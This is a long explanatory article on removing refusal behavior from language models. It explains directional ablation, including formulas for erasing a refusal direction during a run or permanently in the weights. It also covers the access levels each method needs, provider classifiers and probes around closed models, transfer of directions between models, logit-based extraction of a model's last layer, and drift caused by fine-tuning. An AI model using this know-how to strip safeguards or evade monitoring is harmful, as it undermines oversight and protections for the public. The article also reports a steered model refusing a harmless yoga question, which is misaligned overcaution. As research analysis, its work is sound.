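# Directional ablation and fine-tuning APIs as ways to remove safety behavior from closed-weight models

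## Model access from public API to full weights

Large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini refuse some requests because their developers train them to. Directional ablation and customer fine-tuning can both remove this refusal, but how much either matters in practice depends on who has access to which parts of a model. Directional ablation erases a single direction from the numbers a model computes while it runs, so using it requires access to those numbers. With a fine-tuning API, a customer uploads example texts, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer uses the result without receiving the model. Researchers have removed refusal from commercial models this way.

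### Weights, activations and refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes these scores using its weights, which are numbers learned in training that normally stay fixed while the model answers questions. A large model has billions of them. Someone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and change the model without the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a hosted service, often an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back.

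Activations are the numbers a model computes inside itself while it processes one particular text. Change the text and they change too. Most current models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of computation. For each token, a transformer carries a running vector, a list of thousands of numbers, that engineers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result:

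new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

Layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, so a late layer can still use what an early one wrote. The vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the vector's numbers, and some directions track a property of the text, such as its language. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect such a property. The refusal direction is the one along which a model's responses to harmful and harmless requests differ. Directional ablation reduces refusal by removing this direction, either during a run or by permanently editing the weights. Hobbyists call the permanent edit abliteration, a name that now also covers other ways of editing refusal out of the weights.

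Refusal comes from safety training, which follows the initial training on text and shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. A model with this training will typically refuse to write an email that tricks a bank's customers into giving up their passwords, and may offer tips on spotting such emails. The model processes the request as it would any other, and its weights make the opening words of a refusal the most likely continuation, so no separate filter is needed. The model usually keeps the ability to write the email after safety training, which gives people a reason to remove the refusal.

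### The levels of access

People who test models for dangerous capabilities have had to define "access" because developers give them very different amounts of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three classes. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and see its outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives a full view of them. A finer division is more useful for refusal removal. The table's column on what the provider sees follows from whose computers do the work.

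| Level | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the provider still sees | Class in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Answers, sometimes the model's written reasoning | The prompt | Prompts, answers, the account behind them | Black-box |
| Log-probabilities | Also how likely the model rated each token | The prompt | The same | Grey-box |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from the retrained model | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | The examples, the retrained model, its later traffic | Grey-box |
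| Reading activations | Internal vectors for the user's own texts | The prompt | The texts and the activations it hands over, not the later analysis | Grey-box |
| Changing activations during a run | Internal vectors and the effect of altering them | The computation in that run, not the weights | The texts and the alterations, if it hosts the run | White-box |
| Holding the weights | Everything in the model | Everything in the model | Nothing | White-box, with no developer in between |

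Ordinary customers send text to a model and get text back. Providers can monitor this level of access extensively. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests.

Black-box access can include access to a model that does not refuse. Charnock and colleagues classify as black-box both the use of a helpful-only model, which its makers trained or altered not to refuse, and the option to switch off the provider's input and output filters. In either case, the provider has removed the safeguards and the evaluator still sees only text.

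Log-probabilities let the user measure a model's behavior more precisely but give no new way to change it. A model assigns each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A token's probability is e^z, where z is its logit, divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens, and its log-probability is the logarithm of that probability. If a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, a tester who sends the request 100 times has about a 13% chance of never seeing it comply. With log-probabilities, the tester can estimate the chance of compliance directly, at least when the first few words determine whether the answer is a refusal.

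These numbers also reveal a little about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, who used them to work out a model's hidden dimension, the number of entries in the residual stream vector. This is possible because a transformer's last step turns that vector into tens of thousands of scores by a fixed linear rule. The score lists can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the vector has entries, however many lists one collects. Knowing the number of entries does not reveal their values.

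In hosted fine-tuning, the user changes the model's weights without seeing them. The provider's software compares the model's output with each example answer, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight it is training would make that answer more likely, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times. Usually the customer supplies the examples and the provider supplies the loss function, the rule that measures the error. Charnock and colleagues give GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service as an example of a model that customers could fine-tune through an API. The provider receives every training example before the job starts and keeps the new weights on its servers afterwards.

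Conversely, a user who can only read activations sees inside the model but can't change anything there. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless class both kinds of access as grey-box. That suits their purpose of describing how deep an evaluation can go, but the single label doesn't distinguish seeing inside a model from changing it, a difference that matters a good deal for removing refusals.

The boundaries between these categories are also less clear than the table suggests. The opening definition puts fine-tuning under white-box access, but the detailed list counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box. The list also puts viewing activations under grey-box access and changing them under white-box, yet the discussion of grey-box access mentions "latent-space attacks", which are tests that alter internal states. If a provider announced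 that it offers "grey-box access", readers therefore still couldn't tell whether that access was enough to perform an ablation.

A user can change a model's activations during a run without having a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues stress that developers can offer white-box tools through an API, so that the weights never leave their servers, or can invite evaluators on site. With an API, the user sends the change along with the input text, and the provider's servers apply it without altering the weights. The provider can close the service if it objects to what it sees. Charnock and colleagues still warn that access to activations and gradients (the values used in training to decide which way to move each weight) makes reverse engineering easier, and they cite research on recovering internal parameters and, in some cases, weights.

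The main reason for a developer to give outsiders these deeper levels of access is that black-box tests miss things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for giving auditors deep but secure access to non-public information, including model internals.

Someone with a model's full weights can use and modify it without the provider's involvement. They can read and alter activations, retrain with any loss function, and save the changed model, all without leaving a log the developer can see. People can get this access legitimately by downloading an open-weight model, but for a closed-weight model it normally takes theft or a leak.

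### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Training builds the refusal safeguard into a model's weights, so copying the weights copies it too. Providers also run safeguards outside the weights, including classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, account checks, logging, bans, and sometimes safety instructions placed before the user's text. These protect a model only while it runs on a system that has them.

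Anthropic sells one model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's announcement of 9 November, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through verification programs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's test report for the pair, also gives the safeguards as the only difference.

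If the underlying model is the same, the extra safeguards have to sit outside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on pre-release tests, describes this arrangement for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share identical weights. Anthropic blocks harmful cyber use of Fable 5.1 in two stages. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and flags anything it classifies as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Version 5.2 very probably works in much the same way. The probe reads the model's activations but is separate from the weights, so removing it would not change what the model computes.

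A user can usually tell such a block from a refusal, which is text the model wrote. When a classifier fires on Fable 5 or 5.1, a weaker model normally answers instead and the user sees a notice of the switch, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. On the API, customers who have not set up a fallback get a response with a stop reason. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so content the user never typed can trigger them.

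This outer layer greatly reduces the cyber capability available to the public. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. But it found that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when the classifiers fire.

Safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. At the June launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and conceded that some of the requests they caught were harmless. That figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, and it counts sessions of every kind, most of which presumably had nothing to do with hacking or biology. It is therefore not a false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate cases that a detector wrongly flags.

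Relaxing the added classifiers does not turn Mythos into a helpful-only model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the same report that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", which only makes sense if "safeguards" means the added classifiers. Anthropic also has a helpful-only version from the training process, which it treats as a separate model.

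Directional ablation and fine-tuning both act on the refusal behavior in a model's weights. Neither by itself disables a classifier on the provider's servers, so the same altered model can be more or less dangerous depending on where it runs. Assessing either method therefore requires knowing what level of access it needs and who controls that access. That could be a provider, which can refuse a training job or close a service, or anyone who has the weights file.

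## How directional ablation works and what access each step needs

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that erasing one direction from a chat model's activations stops most of its refusals. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 blog post that previewed the paper, recounts that the team first tried to trace the individual components that produce a refusal and found only the rough outlines of a circuit. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that harmful requests of many kinds all put the same feature into the residual stream and the model refuses whenever that feature is there. If this is right, erasing the feature should block refusal, and adding it to a harmless request should cause one. Arithmetic on the activations is enough to test both predictions.

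### Finding the direction

The method starts with two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs the model on both and records the residual stream vectors. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind, averaged the vectors within each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

difference = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

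Averaging cancels much of the variation between individual requests, such as their wording, and keeps the difference between the two sets. Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of thousands, with a harmful mean of (7, 9) and a harmless mean of (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length one.

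A model has a residual stream vector at every layer and token, so this subtraction yields many candidates. Arditi and colleagues took candidates from each layer at the last few tokens before the answer begins, when the model has processed the whole request. They then tested each candidate on 32 more harmful requests and 32 more harmless ones. They looked for a candidate that reduced refusals of harmful requests when removed, caused refusals of harmless requests when added, and otherwise changed the model's behavior little.

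Computing the candidate directions requires only reading activations, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. It takes no gradients and no examples of harmful answers. Choosing among the candidates by the published method also requires the ability to alter activations during a run, because every test does so. Someone who can only read activations would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how cleanly a direction separates the two sets, and couldn't confirm that the direction controls refusal.

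The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of removing or adding it. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

### Removing it during a run

Directional ablation subtracts from each residual stream vector x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. To compute it, multiply the matching entries and add the results. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10):

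r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11

r(r·x) = 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8)

x′ = (5, 10) − (6.6, 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged. In this two-dimensional example, removing the component along r shortens the vector from about 11.2 to 2. In a real model, ablation removes one dimension out of thousands, which is a reason to expect most other abilities to survive.

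Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and every token, because a later layer could add the direction back after a single subtraction. To test the opposite effect, they added the full-length difference vector at a single layer. The models then refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

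Both operations change activations during a computation, which requires white-box access but not a copy of the model. Once the intervention stops, the model refuses again.

### Making it permanent

Editing the weights has the same effect without any intervention at run time. A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying an intermediate vector v by a matrix of weights W. The edit is:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

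Here rᵀW is the list of dot products of r with each column of W, so the edit does to every column what ablation does to x. Multiplying by v shows why the two are equivalent:

W′v = Wv − r(r·Wv)

The right-hand side is the layer's original output with its component along r removed. In the toy case, if W has columns (5, 10) and (1, 0), the edited columns are (−1.6, 1.2) and (0.64, −0.48). Both are multiples of (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to r, so the edited layer's output has no component along r for any input.

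Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream has no component along r if the starting vectors and the layers' outputs have none. The edit therefore has to cover every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the starting vectors, as well as any constants that layers add.

This step requires changing the weights, which in practice means holding them. Arditi and colleagues call this an obvious limitation of their method. They put the compute cost for a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) at under $5. The result is an ordinary weights file that runs in standard software.

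The equivalence fails in part for some model designs. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) points out that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 rescale each layer's output before adding it to the stream, and that the scaling factor differs from entry to entry. If the rescaling doubled the second entry in the toy case, the output (−1.6, 1.2) would become (−1.6, 2.4). Its dot product with r would then be 0.96 rather than zero, so some of the erased direction would return. Ablation during a run avoids this problem if it acts on the stream itself.

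### The 2024 results

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common.

They also tested the permanent edit on six of the models with HarmBench, a standard test of attacks on safety training. Its score is the share of 159 harmful requests for which a classifier judges that the attack got past refusal. Qwen 7B scored 79.2%, up from 7.0% with no attack. Llama-2 7B scored 22.6% with its default system prompt, a text placed before the user's request that in this case includes safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. The two larger Llama 2 models also scored higher without the system prompt, and the 70B version went from 4.4% to 62.9%. Anyone who holds the weights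 can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for a downloaded or stolen model.

The edit did little damage on standard tests of ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on academic knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by −1.4 to +1.5 percentage points. But all five models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

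### Newer models

These models are old, and developers have had time to change how they train refusal. The programmer who created a rival method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), reports that direction-based removal increasingly fails on the latest models. ARA fits changes to the weight matrices so that a layer's outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones, without estimating a direction.

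Young tested that claim in November 2026 on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release. He edited every model with several direction-based methods and with ARA, using the same search budget and the same limit on how much an edit could change the model's answers to harmless prompts. He then used the WildGuard classifier to count the remaining refusals on 972 harmful prompts. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

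| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based removal (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

For direction-based methods, the change ranges from about −1 to +37 points. Four of the five numbers are positive, but most of them are not very reliable, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

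Part of the trouble is that some of the newer models refused more before the edit. The refusal gap in the larger Qwen pair was 13.1 points before the edit and 10.7 after, so the edit worked about as well on the newer model as on the older one. The same is true of the smaller Qwen pair. In the Mistral pair, the newer model started 17.9 points higher and ended slightly lower, so the edit removed more refusal from it.

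The Gemma increase comes entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled himself. The newer model retained 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on those requests, but 6.8 points less on the public test sets. One method also failed on Gemma-4-31B, which still refused as often as the unedited model. Excluding that result, the Gemma change is −1.1 points.

The results also depend on chance, because the search for a good edit is partly random and Young ran it once for each of the larger models. When he repeated the search on the small pair, remaining refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. He estimated the effect of this randomness in two ways, and only the OLMo increase clearly exceeded both estimates.

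The OLMo result fits the ARA developer's claim. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but direction-based edits left far more refusal in the newer one, while ARA did not. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against the claim, because ARA's effectiveness dropped more from the older model to the newer one than that of the direction-based methods, but that comparison rests on one ARA run per model. The paired releases also differ in architecture, size and training, so even a reliable difference would not show that better safety training caused it.

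These edits still remove much of the models' refusal behavior. The best direction-based edit cut the refusal rate from 89.9% to 14.0% on Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August 2026, and from 73.6% to 4.0% on Mistral-Small-3.2. Gemma-4-31B and Olmo-3.1-32B still refused 40.4% and 41.7% of prompts after editing. These results came from a fixed search budget, and lower rates are possible for at least two of the models. Edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B published by other people refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the prompts. Some non-refusals may not be useful to an attacker. In the four larger pairs, a second classifier judged about three quarters of the edited models' non-refusals harmful.

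### One direction or several

Researchers still disagree about whether refusal lies along a single direction. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether removing one direction is enough to stop refusals with whether only one such direction exists.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make the best case against a unique direction. Instead of subtracting averages, they started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changed harmless answers. They then searched for whole regions of such vectors and found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

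λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ zero or positive and not all of them zero

where the b's are vectors at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone controls refusal, so there are infinitely many refusal directions. They also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other once the model's later layers have processed them. Even under a stricter test of independence, more than one direction survived.

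All of this is compatible with the finding that one direction is enough. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) connect the two ideas in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, where they removed and added one, two, three or five directions at a time in two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction produced nearly all of the effect. Directions extracted by different methods also worked about equally well. But when an instruction in the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five directions didn't give reliable control.

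Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also found that the kind of refusal matters. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of these directions still made the models refuse almost everything, and the refusals differed mainly in style. The choice of direction mattered more for removal. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned between 69.5% and 87.1% of the refusals in a pooled test into answers, depending on the model. Removing the direction computed from general safety prompts alone turned at most 14.1% into answers. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a common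 part, but a direction estimated from too narrow a set of requests can miss it.

Two other papers argue that refusal involves more than one direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) describes it as a manifold, roughly a curved region rather than a line, and reports better results from removing several directions. In Young's comparison, a version of that method left fewer refusals than his best single-direction method in only three of ten models, though his version differed from the original and may understate its effectiveness. *Refusal Steering* (2025) examined an open model with 80 billion parameters and concluded that refusal on sensitive topics is distributed over many dimensions, because the entries of the steering vector shrank gradually instead of dropping off after the first few. This is weak evidence that refusal involves more than one direction, because a single direction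 can have many sizeable entries, just as (0.6, 0.8) is one direction with two.

If one direction is often enough, it would help to know why. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces it to the repetitive way in which models learn to refuse. Safety training data is full of answers that open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each such example pushes the model's activations toward producing the same first token, so the pushes point in nearly the same direction. Labunets measures the spread with a quantity called stable rank, which for the first tokens of the training answers is

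stable rank = 1 / (share of answers that begin with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if refusals are split equally among four openings. In a one-billion-parameter model, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the activations and less effective single-direction ablation, which suggests one way to train models that resist it. Young mentions this as a possible explanation for the OLMo result but did not measure stable rank in the OLMo models.

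### Side effects on other behavior

Ablation's effect on a model's other abilities depends on the tool. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four tools and found that scores on school mathematics changed by between −18.81 and +1.51 points, depending on the tool and the model. In the 2026 comparison, average scores across five ability tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

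Studies repeatedly find a loss on TruthfulQA. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), which tested abliteration as a way to stop models from refusing legitimate legal work, reports a drop of 7.1 points, while knowledge, common-sense and instruction-following scores moved by at most one point. Some of this loss comes from using an imprecise direction rather than from removing refusal itself. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average by using directions from their step-by-step search. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with their direction and to 52.8 with the difference of averages.

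Ability tests can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026) looked for such changes by having two ordinary models and their abliterated versions predict whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. The test covered 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Each ordinary model and its abliterated version received identical briefing material. The ordinary models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

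The abliterated models still decided differently. They bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 points for Gemma-4-26B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-30B. Fafuła had predicted this main effect in writing before collecting the data. Both models also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticize their own decision. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. If abliteration simply made models less inhibited, one would expect confidence to rise in both. None of the models, edited or not, showed any skill at picking stocks.

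The shift toward optimism is probably real for these two models, since it appeared in both rising and falling markets. It is much less clear how far it generalizes, because the experiment covers only one task, in Polish, with the model playing one role. Both edited models also came from the same publisher, whose exact procedure isn't fully public, so the results can't show which part of the edit caused the shift. Still, anyone who uses an abliterated model to test what the original could do should consider that its behavior may differ in other ways too.

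### From open models to closed ones

All of these experiments used open-weight models, because outside researchers could read and change their internals. It is reasonable to infer that the same method would work on a closed frontier model such as Claude or GPT, because closed models also learn to refuse through training, and Arditi and colleagues found a usable direction in five model families, across a 40-fold range of sizes and two broad approaches to safety training.

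They nonetheless warn that their findings may not apply to the best proprietary models, and their blog post adds that results could differ for larger models or models trained differently. Among the tested models with published sizes, the largest has 80 billion parameters. Young also turned off written reasoning in the models he tested, whereas many current models reason at length before answering and could reach a refusal during that reasoning. A closed model's developer has the weights and could run the whole procedure itself.

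## Whether directional ablation can be done through a public API

Ordinary customers cannot perform directional ablation on a closed model because a public API doesn't let them read or change the model's activations. However, researchers have recovered the last layer of a few models from API outputs and have transferred refusal directions from one model to another, and fine-tuning services let customers change a model's weights indirectly.

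### What a customer can read and change

Arditi and colleagues found a separate refusal direction for each of their 13 models, using vectors they recorded inside that model. A public API doesn't return these vectors, only text and sometimes log-probabilities for a few of the most likely next tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compares open and closed models but leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users log-probabilities.

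The more basic obstacle is that a customer can't change anything inside the model through an API request. Even if a customer learned the exact refusal direction of a closed model, they would have nowhere to enter it, because a request carries only text and a few settings. Some APIs have offered a setting called logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. It acts on the scores after the last layer has produced them, so it can't remove anything from the residual stream.

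Prompts do influence activations. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker adds to a request to get past refusal, suppress the refusal direction as the model processes the prompt, so text alone can weaken the signal that ablation erases. But such a suffix is a jailbreak, an input that gets past safety training, rather than ablation. The attacker has to find a string that suppresses the direction, the model itself stays the same, and the provider receives the string along with the request.

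### What API outputs have revealed about the last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used API outputs to recover the last-layer weight matrix of two small closed OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This matrix turns the final residual stream vector into token scores. The attack also revealed each model's hidden dimension, or width, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

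They also recovered the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI confirmed the numbers. They estimated that extracting the full matrix would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not extract it, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same kind of leak at about the same time and published an estimated width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

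OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defenses, including limiting logit bias and adding noise to the scores. They also showed how a provider could disguise a model's width by making a model of width 768 appear to have width 1,024.

This matrix is of very little use for ablating refusal. It belongs to the last layer, while ablation acts on the residual stream throughout the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past that layer, because the computation before it is nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. Having a copy of the matrix also doesn't let an attacker change the original, which stays on the provider's servers.

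Even the last layer comes out in unknown coordinates. The model computes its scores as Wh, where W is the matrix and h is the final vector. For any invertible matrix G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so a different matrix paired with a different vector gives identical scores. Suppose one row of W is (1, 2) and h is (3, 4). The score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. A row of (2, 2) with a vector of (1.5, 4) also gives 11. The scores can't show which pair the model actually uses, and Carlini and colleagues proved that their attack cannot recover W exactly for a transformer with a residual stream.

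### Why a direction from an open model does not carry over directly

An attacker who can't read a closed model's activations can't simply substitute the refusal direction from an open-weight model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that two models' internal vectors lie in spaces with different dimensions and different bases. If the widths differ, the direction has the wrong number of entries. If the widths match, the entries still don't correspond, because nothing in training makes the 500th entry of one model's vectors represent the same thing as the 500th entry of another's.

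The toy direction (0.6, 0.8) shows what can go wrong. Imagine a second model that stores exactly the same information, but with every vector rotated by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Its refusal direction is (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the first model's:

0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0

Erasing (0.6, 0.8) in the second model would leave its refusal signal untouched and delete something else.

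Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for eight independently trained models and found an average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, of less than 0.01. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically score about 0.01. This is what one would expect if the models used unrelated coordinates, so it doesn't show that they handle refusal differently.

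Models that share an ancestor are an exception, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and mostly preserves their coordinates. Xu and Sheng found similarities of 0.68 to 0.93 between seven base models and their popular fine-tuned versions. If a company builds a closed model from a public one, outsiders could probably estimate its refusal direction from the public model, but they still couldn't remove it through the API.

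### Translating directions between models

Researchers can translate a direction from one model to another if they know how the two models' coordinates relate, which they usually learn from activations that both models produce on the same texts. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) moved a refusal-suppressing vector between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It worked about as well as a vector computed in the receiving model, although they scored only 15 responses at each strength. The two models belong to the same family and share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

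In later work, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) transferred refusal suppression between model families, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method outperformed earlier translation methods on all three test sets of harmful requests. Sadeghi and Becker did not test refusal, but they moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three model families and found that the translated directions had only 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own.

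*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports the most striking results. The receiving model never had to process a harmful prompt before the edit. A direction from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model cut a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's refusal rate from 98% to 2%. In another pair of models, the rate fell from 95% to 14%. These figures need replication. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it describes one receiving model, GPT-OSS-20B, as an anonymized internal research model, although OpenAI has released an open-weight model under that name.

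None of these transfer methods can be carried out through a public API, because they all require access to the receiving model's internals. Cristofano read the receiving model's activations on harmless prompts and then edited its weights. Bello et al. and Sudakov et al. needed activations from both models to learn the translation, and had to alter the receiving model's activations to use it. Sudakov et al. list as a limitation that their method can be used only on open models or by a closed model's provider. Transfer may save an attacker some work on a model whose internals are already accessible.

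### Whether similar answers imply similar internals

A researcher without access to a closed model's activations could look for an open model that behaves like it and assume that the two work alike inside. Chlenski and colleagues tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they measured how strongly a model favored one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and measured how much that preference changed, to find which sentences the answer depended on.

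They measured agreement between two models with r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. So when two models give similar answers, those answers often depend on different parts of the text.

That contrast arises partly because the scores pool questions with different correct answers. Two competent models will both lean toward "yes" where the correct answer is yes and toward "no" where it is no, which raises their agreement on answers. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappears (0.498 against 0.428 for one answer, and 0.407 against 0.429 for the other). On questions that both models got right, they agreed more about the effects of deletions than about the strength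 of their answers, so the gap is not a general rule. The modest agreement on deletions is still a problem for anyone who wants to use one model to explain another, since random noise can't account for most of the disagreement.

Measurements inside the five open models are more relevant to ablation. Deleting a sentence shifted the final internal vector by similar amounts in different models, with a median r² of 0.843. The models agreed much less on how far that shift pointed toward one answer or the other, with a median of 0.201, so comparing only the size of the shift would overstate how alike they are. Chlenski and colleagues did not study refusal or transferred directions, so this is indirect evidence against using an open model as a stand-in to find a closed model's refusal direction.

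### What fine-tuning does to the refusal direction

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer change a closed model's weights, but only through training examples, so the customer can't choose to subtract a particular direction. Researchers study how this kind of training affects the refusal direction in open-weight models, where they can compare activations before and after training.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on a mixture of reasoning problems and general conversation, and recomputed the refusal direction as training progressed. The direction drifted from the original in all three, most sharply during the first pass through the data. The training data was ordinary and was not designed to remove refusal.

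Drift in the direction might not weaken refusal, because the later layers could change along with it and the model could go on refusing using the shifted direction. Du and colleagues therefore added a penalty to training that kept activations from moving along the original direction. The models then drifted less and lost less of their safety behavior. A mild penalty achieved this without hurting performance on the new tasks, so it is less likely that the models stayed safer because they learned less. This is good evidence that drift contributes to the loss of refusal, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

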